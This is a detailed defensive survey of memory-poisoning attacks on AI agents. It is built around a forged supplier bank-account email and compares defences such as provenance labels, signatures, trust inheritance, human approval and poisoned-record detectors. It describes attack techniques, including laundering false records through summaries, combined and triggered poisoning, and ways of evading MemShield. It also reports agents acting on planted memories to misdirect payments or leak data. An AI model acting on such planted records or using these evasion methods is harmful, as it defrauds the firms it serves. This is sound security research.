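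Five models answered, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two other models graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities. No model reached an average of 15 out of 20. In a subset of 60 cases, one grader gave an average of 3.27 for noticing the conflict but only 1.54 for asking a question that would help settle it. The other grader's averages were 3.02 and 1.69. A model might therefore describe the dispute over Northgate's account accurately and still pay one of the two accounts without asking.

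Models also differ in how likely they are to leave a question open. When Schuster and colleagues offered models the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, two OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. Adding the invented sources lowered Qwen's figure to 45.8%. If the model reading the records rarely abstains and favors official-looking sources, record B's mention of the supplier's portal could determine its answer.

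Yang and colleagues found that fixed rules were a poor substitute for judgement. Choosing the newest value, the majority value or the highest-ranked source always produced an answer, even though no answer was justified. The majority vote was tied in 28% of their cases about preferences that depend on circumstances. Always asking the user avoided false certainty but could delay help the agent was able to give.

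They propose a two-step method instead. The model first picks one of six actions: commit to an answer, give an answer for each circumstance, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. It then writes a reply that carries out that action. They instruct the model to be as decisive as the evidence allows, but more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. With this method, all three models they tested matched their actions to the evidence better, although Gemini's overall score barely changed. For a payment to a disputed account, the obvious action is to verify.

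### Getting both records to the reader

None of this helps if the memory system retrieves only one of the conflicting records. Yang and colleagues also ran their cases through four memory systems and checked how often the retrieved records showed the whole conflict. Letta preserved it in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. When one side was missing, the models tended to give a plausible answer based on the other.

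In a test of Memanto, Abtahi and colleagues widened the search by raising the number of retrieved records from 10 to 40 and loosening the similarity threshold. Accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 56.6% to 77.0%, but the model had to read about four times as much text. The test involved no attacker, and a wider search can also retrieve more harmful records.

Extra records can distract the model too. In the 60-case subset, adding six related but irrelevant records lowered the average total score from 13.26 to 12.63 out of 20.

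The third premise, that passing on both records takes few extra resources, holds up well once the search has found them. In DebateGraph's later run, surface used 11,550 tokens per question and collapse used 11,318, a difference of 2%. The prompt had a fixed budget of 1,500 tokens for retrieved text under both rules. The main use of resources is searching widely enough to find the second record.

For Northgate, collapse would give the invoice agent a single line stating that the account ends in 9082. Under surface, with metadata that the receiving software had recorded properly, it would get something like this:

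| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ends 4417 | Ends 9082 |
| Written by | Finance manager | Invoice agent |
| Arrived through | Direct entry | Incoming email |
| Source named in the text | None | Northgate's supplier portal (unchecked) |
| Received | 3 March | 2 April |
| Start date | 3 March | 2 April, taken from the email |
| Used for a payment | 31 March | Never |

This gives the agent good reasons to hesitate. If the table left out the channel and listed the portal simply as "source", record B would look newer and better sourced, and the agent might well choose it.

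### Asking a person to decide

Waiting for confirmation was one of Wang's four strategies, and two proposals build it into the memory software. In Memanto, a new record that contradicts an old one triggers a notice before the store saves it. As Abtahi and colleagues describe it, the agent then has three options:

- **Supersede:** replace the old record, which stays in the store for audits.
- **Retain:** keep the old record.
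- **Annotate:** keep both, with a flag for human review.

A person sees the conflict at this stage only if the agent chooses to annotate. The forged notice could influence that choice if the agent has just read it. Memanto compares a new record only with records of the same type, and whoever saves the record picks one of 13 types. If record A is stored as a "fact" and record B as an "instruction" to pay the account ending in 9082, Memanto would miss the conflict. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark they used systematically tests contradictory memories, so Memanto's high scores don't show how well it handles them.

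The security firm Forcepoint would send such conflicts to the user by default. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes scoring each new record for risk before storing it. A contradiction with an existing record adds 40 points, and the software holds the new record until the user confirms it. A change to banking details adds another 20, whatever the source. Phrases such as "from now on" and contacts or vendors that the organisation hasn't dealt with before each add 30.

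Record B would score at least 60, and the agent would correctly keep using record A in the meantime. But a genuine change of bank would get the same 60 points, so the score identifies records that need checking but doesn't show which are false.

Faizan presents this as a concept and hasn't evaluated it. The article's sample program omits the contradiction check and mostly looks for wording such as "official" or "urgent". The sentence "Northgate Supplies' bank account ends 9082" would get only 25 points, for being unconfirmed, which is below the program's limit of 50. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also objects that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats a false record that gets through.

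### How carefully people review requests

Confirmation works only if the person reads the request before clicking. There seems to be little direct evidence on requests to settle conflicting memories, but several studies cover similar requests to approve an agent's actions.

In the largest study, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that regularly asked for permission. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

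The company used these results to justify replacing most requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But data from ordinary use suggests a similar habit. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, perhaps because they pay more attention to less routine requests, or because plans more often need changes.

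Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

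Better approval requests may help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each review six harmless and six harmful actions proposed by an agent, using one of four screens. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient both look fine.

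| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

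Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but that advantage is uncertain because the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful proposals. Half of the proposals were harmful, so the volunteers may have been more suspicious than a finance manager who sees one forged notice a year.

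The last screen restates the user's instructions, gives the exact action, describes its combined effect in a sentence or two, and links to the evidence. It doesn't label the action as good or bad. A request about the Northgate payment could follow the same plan:

| Part of the request | What the finance manager sees |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Pay Northgate's invoice |
| Exact action | Transfer the money to the account ending in 9082 |
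| Overall effect | The money would go to an account the firm has never paid. The number comes from an email received on 2 April and differs from the one you entered on 3 March. |
| Evidence | Links to the email, the 3 March message and the 31 March payment |

A firm should ask users to confirm changes only to bank accounts and other facts where a mistake is expensive, because people who have to confirm every changed preference will probably start approving changes without reading them.

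A careful finance manager still can't tell from this screen whether Northgate has changed banks. They need to phone the supplier on a number the firm had before the email arrived, since a forged notice can include a forged phone number. Like the directory in Kwon's test, the call would provide a second source outside the memory store.

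## Tying a record's authority to its true origin

Showing both Northgate records in the prompt helps only if the fields beside the account numbers are accurate. The receiving software should therefore set every field that can decide a conflict, and a record should never gain authority when a model copies or summarises it. This requires six measures: authenticated writers, system-assigned times and channels, signatures, inherited trust, separate memory areas, and a check before the agent acts.

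### Writers, times and channels

If everyone who writes to the store has to log in, the software can fill in the author field from the login, as MemClaw's gateway does. An outsider then can't create a record that names the finance manager as its author. The software can also record when content arrived and through which channel. It would then label record B as an incoming email, whatever source and start date the forged notice gives. A rule that ranks channels, like LEDGER's, can then keep record A.

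These labels are only as reliable as the code that assigns them. Zep tells developers to base the source label on the authenticated route by which the content arrived, never on the model or the content. For tools, Louck suggests using connections in which both sides prove their identity, or having the tool sign its responses. If Northgate's real portal signed its responses, the software could distinguish them from an email that merely mentions the portal.

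### Signatures over content and metadata

An attacker with direct access to the database can bypass the login and write any label. Such records can be detected if each record has a signature, a short code that the receiving software computes from the record and a secret key. Changing even one digit of the record changes the code, and nobody without the key can work out the new one. AWS recommends signing each memory record when writing it, recomputing the signature when reading it, and treating a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

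The signature has to cover content and metadata together. If the software signed them separately, an attacker could combine the signed label "finance manager, direct entry" from record A with the signed text "account ends 9082" from record B, and the result would pass both checks.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested signatures on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. False records inserted directly into the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases without a defence and in none with signatures, because the search skipped every record that lacked a valid signature. The signature covers the content, session and timestamp, so a store that settles conflicts by source, author or status would have to sign those fields too.

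Signing individual records doesn't reveal deletions. If someone erased record A, a contradictory record B would still have a valid signature, and nothing would remain to contradict it. Sharma assumes the attacker can add records but not change or delete them. The signing key also needs protection. In the MemoryTrap demonstration, signatures could have exposed the overwritten memory files only if the installed code couldn't reach the key. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days. In SMSR, this invalidates all earlier memories, so keeping them longer would require re-signing them.

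### SMSR and attackers who can log in

A forged email that the agent reads and saves gets a valid signature, because it enters through the normal route. SMSR's second component is meant to limit the damage from such records:

1. The search returns the 20 signed records closest to the question.
2. The software draws 5 of the 20 at random, and a model answers from those 5 alone. It does this five times.
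3. A second model, the judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The agent gives an answer that has the most common label.

Sharma derives an upper limit on the attack success rate, called a certificate. If one of the 20 records is false, a random draw of 5 misses it with probability 15/20 = 75%. In the worst case, every draw that includes the false record produces a malicious answer. The attacker then wins if at least three of the five draws include it, which has a probability of

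10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%

The limit rises quickly with more false records or a smaller pool. The measured rates come from 450 trials each.

| Records in the pool | False records among them | Certified limit | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
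| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Keeping the limit at 10% or lower requires a pool of 21 records when there is one false record, 39 when there are two and 57 when there are three. In the Northgate case, the forged email, the agent's note about it and the weekly summary could already count as three false records.

In a more realistic test, an attacker used only ordinary messages and the agent wrote the false record itself. SMSR reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. A version of A-MemGuard did about as well in Sharma's comparison, at 3.8% against SMSR's 8.0%, but it does not provide a certificate.

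The judge is the weakest part of the design. Each test question came with a correct answer and a malicious one, and Sharma doesn't explain how a judge would recognise them in a real company. If the judge could identify Northgate's account, the agent could use the judge's answer directly. The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes, but with three possible labels, it can tie for first place with two votes in a 2–2–1 split. When the attacker used reworded copies in the smaller pools, the measured rates were slightly above the limit in all three cases, though chance could explain that.

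Random draws also treat record A the same as record B. If record A is the only one of the 20 with the right account, there is only a 10.4% chance that at least three of the five draws include it, so the agent would often have no account number to give. The method works better for facts that many records support than for a slot that only one or two records mention. It also takes ten model calls per question instead of one.

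### Inheriting the least trusted origin

The agent's note and the weekly summary would look like the agent's own work, although both derive from the forged email. To prevent this, the software can give every derived record the lowest trust level among its inputs:

trust(derived record) = min(trust of each input)

The note and the summary then rank no higher than an incoming email, however official their wording. Louck applies the same rule to tools, so even a trusted tool's output is untrusted if the tool was given untrusted text.

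The rule needs a reliable record of what each item derives from. Margalit and colleagues tested this on MemClaw, a product that some of them sell. They created 50 chains of records, each four derivation steps long, and reconstructed every chain, identifying the correct writer at each step.

Inheritance can also lower trust too far. If a weekly summary draws on thirty messages from the finance manager and one email from a stranger, the whole summary gets the email's trust level. In Zep, a fact drawn from both a customer database and a web page carries both labels, and an agent restricted to the customer database can't read it. Keeping facts as separate records instead of merging them into one summary limits how far a single bad input spreads.

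*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version of this idea. (This is not the Wang of *TOKI* or *MemPoison*.) It stores each record's ancestors in a graph and multiplies several factors to get a path trust between 0 and 1. The main factors are the lowest trust among the original sources, a penalty for risky ancestors (0.25 if one is untrusted), a reduction for each rewrite, and the writer's reliability, normally 0.95. A trusted ancestor adds a small bonus.

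Suppose the forged email has a source trust of 0.5 and an "untrusted" label, and record A comes from a fully trusted source:

- Weekly summary based on the email: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.10
- Record A: 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 × 1.05 = 1.00

Searches rank records by similarity multiplied by path trust, so record A ranks far higher. When the agent proposes an action, the software checks the supporting records again. It requires a trust of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one such as a payment, and it blocks any high-risk action that relies on a record with an untrusted ancestor. Summarizing lowers the trust of legitimate records too. After two summaries, record A would have a path trust of about 0.74, so the agent would need further confirmation to pay Northgate.

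Wang and colleagues ran each method on 2,700 simulated office, software and research tasks, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Unsafe actions, all tasks | Attack success, tasks with a poisoned source | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector store | 28.4% | 30.9% | 88.8% |
| Checks each record's own labels only | 20.8% | 36.4% | 88.0% |
| MAP-Graph | 1.5% | 0% | 90.2% |

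Ancestry matters, as the middle row shows, because a summary's own labels can be clean when its source's are not. The check before acting made the largest difference. Without it, 27.0% of MAP-Graph's tasks ended in an unsafe action, compared with 8.6% without the trust calculation. The complete system took 41 unsafe actions, all in the 450 tasks designed to test how it handled risky actions. It made exactly the right decision in only 72.7% of tasks. In the rest, it often intervened, but not in the way the task called for.

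These results show how well warnings carry over to derived records. The benchmark supplied the trust labels, including those on poisoned sources, so the study didn't test how well a firm could assign them. The researchers also reset the memory after every task, so they didn't test long-term use.

### Separate memory areas

Separate memory areas limit how many agents and users a false record can reach. Zep keeps each user's memories in a separate graph and recommends reviewing anything that goes into a shared one. If the marketing and invoice agents have separate areas, a page the marketing agent reads can't change what the invoice agent remembers about Northgate. Separation also stops attacks like MINJA, in which one user plants a record for another to retrieve, but it doesn't protect against a forged email sent to the invoice agent itself.

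The software has to enforce the boundaries on every route into the store. MemClaw separates memories by agent, team and customer, and its searches respected these limits. But Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could read other teams' memories within the same customer account by requesting a record by its identifier. The company fixed this during the study. Zep recommends removing forbidden records before ranking the rest. Otherwise, an attacker could fill the candidate list with records that the filter then discards, leaving few useful ones.

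Separation makes an agent somewhat less informed. When Wang and colleagues removed MAP-Graph's permission check, overall task success rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden record succeeded.

### What origin-bound authority proves

Louck combines most of these steps in a system called TMA-NM. It decides whether a value may be used in an action such as a payment as follows:

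1. Find the untrusted records that propose the value. If there are none, allow the action.
2. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, allow it once.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Account 9082 comes from an email and no trusted source confirms it, so the agent can't pay it. If Northgate really had changed banks, a bank's confirmation service and the firm's supplier register could together approve the new number, or the finance manager could. The manager's authorisation covers one payment of a fixed amount to a fixed account, so nobody can swap the account afterwards.

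The paper's central concept is malleability. A defence is malleable if any of Louck's three laundering methods, such as having the agent summarise a record, can raise that record's authority. It is non-malleable if, for every record x and every combination τ of these methods,

authority(τ(x)) ≤ authority(x)

Louck proves three results about a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. A program called a model checker examined every state the model can reach:

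- Any rule that relies on a record's text, or on derivation links that rewriting can break, allows an untrusted record to cause an action.
- Without origin labels assigned at the time of writing, an attack also succeeds.
- With TMA-NM's rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a successful attack.

The model checker also confirmed that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of records and sessions, but no program has checked that argument.

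The proof assumes that the software labels every channel correctly, that attackers can't forge those labels, and that they don't control the user's means of authorising actions. In tests with eight models, the attack success rate against TMA-NM was 0%. TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts with four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence. In a test with Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50% of cases without TMA-NM and in none with it. Both versions carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The test software assigned the origin labels correctly, so these results mainly show that the rule works as Louck intended.

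Louck also tested what happens when trusted sources confirm a false value. The attack failed with one compromised source but succeeded in 67% of cases with two independent ones. Requiring three sources brought this back to 0%. If two compromised sources shared an owner or a data supplier, the software counted them as one and blocked the attack.

However, the requirement for two sources applies only if the value comes from an untrusted record. If a tool that the firm trusts were compromised and wrote 9082 into memory, step 1 would find no untrusted record and allow the payment.

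### Never paying from memory

Zep recommends a stricter rule, that a value copied from memory should never authorise an action. To pay Northgate, the software would use the approved account number in the firm's supplier database, whatever the memory store contains. Even record A, which the finance manager typed in, couldn't authorise a payment. The rule therefore also protects against the manager's typing errors, if the database is correct.

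Zep sells a memory product, but this rule limits what customers can do with it, so it is unlikely to be a sales pitch, though it does make customers responsible for the final check. Other sources offer some support. AAIF's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* argues that memory good enough to help write an explanation isn't automatically good enough to authorise a change to a live system. It cites a test in which a warning about the origin of stored text reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, which is still far too high for payments. In Kwon's experiment, a correct directory outside the store let all three models make the right decision every time.

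The most detailed support comes from *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at AWS, which sells an agent memory service. In their system, the model that plans and acts never reads untrusted memories. It gets a placeholder for each one, while a second model without access to tools searches the text. To use record B in a payment, the first model must request the value behind the placeholder. A person or another model then sees the exact number, its source and the user's original instruction, and accepts or rejects the request.

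Jiang and colleagues prove that a value reaches a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone approved it for that tool. A proof-checking program verified the core of this result for a single user. An approval in PerMIT lets the agent reuse the value with the same tool, whereas Louck's authorisation works only once. The finance manager therefore doesn't have to confirm Northgate's account every month, but one mistaken approval of 9082 would also cover later payments.

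They tested the system with Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants a dormant instruction to leak data. The table gives the average score for useful memory tasks, with the attack success rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no defence | 86 (0) | 73 (10) | 68 (80) | 99 (20) |
| Ordinary search, untrusted tools switched off | 51 (0) | 48 (0) | 32 (0) | 67 (0) |
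| PerMIT, every request accepted | 97 (0) | 93 (10) | 91 (10) | 89 (0) |
| PerMIT, perfect user | 97 (0) | 93 (0) | 91 (0) | 89 (0) |
| PerMIT, the same model approves | 93 (0) | 88 (0) | 91 (0) | 83 (0) |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model approves | 83 (0) | 84 (0) | 71 (0) | 84 (0) |

Switching off untrusted tools made the agents much less useful. PerMIT reduced their usefulness far less, and with three of the four models it scored higher than ordinary search without a defence, although its different search method may explain that. With the small Qwen model as the approver, Kimi's score fell by 20 points, presumably because Qwen rejected many harmless values. The attack often failed even without a defence, so most of the zeros in the table are weak evidence of protection. The "perfect user" is also unrealistic, since people in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands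 they saw.

Louck's results show a similar drawback. TMA-NM carried out every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed, but it always required the user's confirmation when a legitimate value came only from an untrusted source. When Louck stopped trusted sources from confirming values, task success fell from 96% to 77%. It is unknown how often a real firm would have two independent sources for a routine fact.

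The independent work thus supports checking untrusted values outside the memory store. None of it compares Zep's absolute rule with a softer one that lets the agent act on values the user typed in. For bank accounts and access rights, the absolute rule adds little work, because a firm already keeps these in a database. Most preferences and informal agreements exist only in memory, so applying the rule to them would defeat the purpose of having a memory. The check also fails if the agent can update the supplier database from its own memory, because the database would then return the same false number.

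### Where the true origin doesn't help

These labels can all be accurate even when the account number is wrong. Suppose an attacker takes over the finance manager's account and enters 9082. The author, channel, time and signature are all valid. Louck's rule and PerMIT would both accept the value, because it came from the user's account. A lookup in the supplier database would stop the payment, unless the manager's account can also edit that database.

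An honest source can also be wrong. The finance manager might mistype the number, or Northgate might send a genuine letter with an old account on it. Jiang and colleagues note that a trusted value in their system is one with an authorised origin, not necessarily a correct one.

The hardest case is a false conclusion drawn from a genuine document. Northgate's real invoice might mention an account ending in 9082 for returned deposits, and the agent might save that account as the one for payments. The record correctly names the invoice as its origin, but the invoice doesn't support what the record states. In MAP-Graph, a single summary of a fully trusted document keeps a path trust of about 0.87, which is just enough for a payment. Louck's design gives the agent's own notes a lower level that lets them inform an answer but not trigger an action, and LEDGER likewise ranks the assistant's own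 statements lowest.

Even that protection requires the software to know which record the agent relied on. Louck acknowledges that the software may not be able to trace an account number that the agent pieced together from several records. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the inputs behind an action aren't directly visible and have to be inferred from the model's behaviour, an inference that existing defences can only approximate.

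## Detecting poisoned records and repairing the store

Accurate origin labels don't catch every false record, so a firm also needs ways to detect false records and to repair a store that has accepted them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by when they act: before the agent stores a record, after a search returns it, or just before it affects a decision. Software can also search the log of an agent's actions for signs of an attack. The information available differs at each point:

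| When the check runs | What it can examine | What it can't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The new record, its source label and the records already in the store | Later questions and later records |
| Retrieval | The question and all the records that the search returned | Records that the search missed |
| Action | What the agent looked up and what it did or proposes to do | Whether the value it used is true |

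Many of the checks that run when a memory is saved look for hidden commands. Dash and colleagues tried four existing prompt-injection detectors on memory poisoning, and none combined a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate. Even PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, missed too many attacks. *MemForm*, which tests attacks on the step that turns experience into memories, found that a keyword filter helped little and a model judge helped only modestly.

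*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a check that runs when records are retrieved. A model compares each record with the current question and drops it if it is irrelevant, contains an instruction from an untrusted source or makes an outside claim that nobody can verify. An instruction falsely labelled as coming from a trusted source could therefore get through. The check also can't recover a record's origin if an earlier summary left it out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this limit applies to any check based only on a retrieved record's wording.

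Checks made when a record is written tend to take less computation, because each record needs only one. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its write-time filter adds a delay of about 2 milliseconds per record. A consistency check at retrieval, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, has to run again for every question.

### Why checking records one at a time fails

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark called MemPoison, with 1,227 cases of three kinds. (It is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues.) Applied to Northgate, the three kinds would look like this:

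- **Harmful alone (353 cases).** A single record states the falsehood, as record B does.
- **Harmful in combination (253 cases).** One record mentions that Northgate has two accounts, another that it prefers the newer one, and another that the newer one ends in 9082. The attack works only if the agent puts them together.
- **Harmful on a later trigger (621 cases).** A record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing the month-end report.

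The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of store and retrieved three records per question. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Harmful alone | In combination | On a trigger | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 52 | 77 | 63 |
| Consistency check at writing | 5 | 23 | 28 | 20 |
| Model judge at writing | 12 | 22 | 19 | 18 |
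| Memory sanitization | 8 | 30 | 37 | 27 |
| Filter for unusual records | 41 | 20 | 54 | 43 |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44 | 17 | 72 | 52 |
| Consistency check, unusual-record filter and source ranking together | 4 | 12 | 14 | 11 |

Memory sanitization is the benchmark's version of a defence by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, whose trust scores failed badly in their own health-record tests. All the defences in the table left accuracy on harmless tasks almost unchanged, at 93% to 94%. Without a defence, newer models weren't clearly safer. GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, at 67%, and GPT-4o the lowest, at 55%.

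The consistency check stopped about 90% of the attacks that used one plainly harmful record, but only 56% of the combined attacks and 64% of the triggered ones. It compares a new record with what the store holds at that moment, and a statement that Northgate has two accounts contradicts nothing there. Source ranking did little against single records but worked well against combinations, presumably because the attack fails if any piece drops out of the top three search results. When a search returned all the pieces despite a defence applied when records were written, they caused the harmful answer in 84% of cases.

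Gao and colleagues are partly right to describe combined and triggered attacks as a structural blind spot for checks made when a record is written, but some of these records look suspicious from the start. Their example of a triggered record tells the agent to send copies of a financial report to an outside address, which a careful judge could question before any report is due. The model judge reduced the success rate of triggered attacks from 77% to 19%.

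The researchers also removed the false records from the search results and asked the model again. This turned 89% to 96% of the harmful answers into correct ones, depending on the kind of attack. To study combinations, they measured how much the answer changed without each record and without both:

interaction = effect of removing record 1 + effect of removing record 2 − effect of removing both

Suppose the effect is 1 if removal stops the attack and 0 if it doesn't. For two pieces that the attack needs, the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so removing either is enough. For two copies of the same falsehood, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so both must be removed. The agent's note about account 9082 is such a copy, so deleting only record B would leave the agent with the wrong number.

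### MemShield and coordinated writes

An attacker who plants several records may leave traces in their metadata. MemShield, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for these traces in each batch of records that a search returns. It has three tiers:

1. Software calculates a score from the records' metadata, without reading their content, and flags the batch if the score is too high.
2. If the first tier doesn't flag the batch, a model judges how likely each record is to be malicious. The software flags the batch if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.
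3. If neither tier flags the batch, the agent may use it.

The first tier combines three numbers between 0 and 1. In one example, a search returns four records. One is from a wiki, and the other three are from a single writer, who wrote them two seconds apart in one session.

- **Timing:** the share of pairs written close together. Three of the six pairs qualify, so this is 0.50.
- **Writers:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records, or 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.
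- **Context:** the largest share of records from one session, or 3/4 = 0.75.

These give a combined score of 0.91. MemShield flags the batch because this exceeds the threshold of 0.78, which is set so that 95% of clean batches score below it.

The second tier comes with a guarantee about false alarms. The software runs the judge on N clean batches and sets the threshold so that about a share α of them would exceed it. If future clean batches resemble these, then

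chance that the judge flags a clean batch ≤ α + 1 / (N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit is 0.05 + 0.032 = 0.082, or 8.2%. MemShield as a whole flagged 9.6% of clean batches, although Deshmukh and Das say in the abstract that it stayed within the limit. The formula covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds more false alarms.

The MemShield evaluation covered 48 combinations of models, search methods and question sets, each with 30 clean batches and 60 poisoned ones. MemShield detected 99% of the poisoned batches on average. The metadata check alone also detected 99%, and the judge alone detected 38%, so the judge added almost nothing to the detection rate.

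The reported 67.8% reduction in calls to the judge depends on the mix of batches. Two-thirds were poisoned, and the first tier flagged nearly all of those without a model call. In an ordinary store, almost every batch would be clean and go on to the judge, so the reduction would be small.

An attacker who knows about MemShield can evade much of its detection. Detection fell to 87% when the attacker spread the writes over time, 73% when they used different writers, and 47% when they evaded all three measures at once. The first tier can't detect a lone false record, a case Deshmukh and Das exclude from the problem they address. Record B on its own would therefore reach the judge, which would read an ordinary sentence about a bank account.

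Honest records can look coordinated too. If the finance manager enters four facts about Northgate in one sitting, the three numbers are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00. All three are higher than in the poisoned example, so MemShield would flag the manager's records.

### Looking for an attack in the agent's actions

A check can examine the agent's behaviour instead of the records. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which a false memory makes an agent send information to the attacker. If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, and the software logs each call, the log of a successful attack must show the agent looking up a memory and then sending something. Leong found this pattern in all 289 successful attacks that met these conditions.

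The pattern does not appear in the log if the software puts memories into the prompt automatically. In a version of MINJA with GPT-4.1, all 80 successful attacks left the pattern when the agent used a memory tool, and none of 141 did when the software supplied the memory. The test used few distinct scenarios, but the difference follows from the design. OpenClaw would leave the pattern because its model searches its memory, while HERMES would not because it loads its memory into the system prompt. Developers can close this gap by logging the software's retrievals as well as the agent's.

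Even with complete logs, the pattern is a poor alarm, because agents also look things up before sending ordinary messages. An invoice agent that looks up an account before each payment would set it off every time. Across 13 models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions contained the pattern. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would indicate a real attack. With an added check on the recipient, the alarm still flagged 45% of legitimate messages. An earlier version of the study recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice and now treats the pattern as a precondition for an attack.

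### Why a restart leaves the record in place

Suppose Northgate reports an unpaid invoice and the firm realises that its agent paid the wrong account. The usual response to a security incident is to fix the software that let the attacker in, change passwords and restart the agent. This leaves record B in the store, which is separate from the running program, so the restarted agent finds it again. Retraining the model may make it more cautious, but it doesn't remove the record either, so every later session and any other agent that shares the store can still read the false account number.

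Singh and Singhal (2026) tested this sequence with two agent frameworks. The unauthorised behaviour continued after the standard response and stopped only after they purged the memory, so they argue that purging should be a required step after an incident. They call the underlying fault "provenance laundering", a term close to Zhan and colleagues' "authority laundering". The abstract for their April 2026 conference presentation gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often a partial clean-up would have been enough.

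### Finding copies and restoring the old value

Purging record B requires finding everything derived from it. *Selective Revocation and Replay* proposes a method for stores that keep links between records. It starts from records that someone has already identified as suspicious, revokes everything derived from them, and repeats only the affected writes. If that can't produce a reliable result, it returns the store to an earlier state. For Northgate, a full repair would go as follows:

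1. Remove record B, the agent's note about it and the weekly summary.
2. Write the summary again from its other sources, so that its true contents survive.
3. Remove the end date of 2 April that record B caused the store to give record A.
4. Check every payment the agent has made since 2 April.

The third step is easy to miss, but deleting record B doesn't make record A current again if the store has closed it. In a store like Graphiti, which notes when it closed each fact, someone can look for facts that it closed when the false one arrived. If the store deleted record A, its value has to come from a backup or the original message. Marking record B as revoked isn't enough either, because Shen and colleagues found that ordinary searches may still return revoked records.

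If records aren't linked to each other, a firm can delete them by source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that examined the content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. The format gives every entry a source label, so the purge removed even falsehoods that the attacker had laundered. In the stores that Xu and colleagues studied, models rewrote outside content as the user's own history, so a search for untrusted sources would miss those records.

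In the *memorywire* test, every automatic method that preserved true information failed when an otherwise true record from a trusted source contained a harmful instruction. Deleting such a record also deletes the true information in it, so *memorywire* sets the record aside for a person to review.

### Restoring a backup

A backup that the attacker couldn't reach restores displaced values without the need to trace copies. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups in protected storage allowed a full recovery from all eight attacks tested, but an attack destroyed backups that the agent itself could change.

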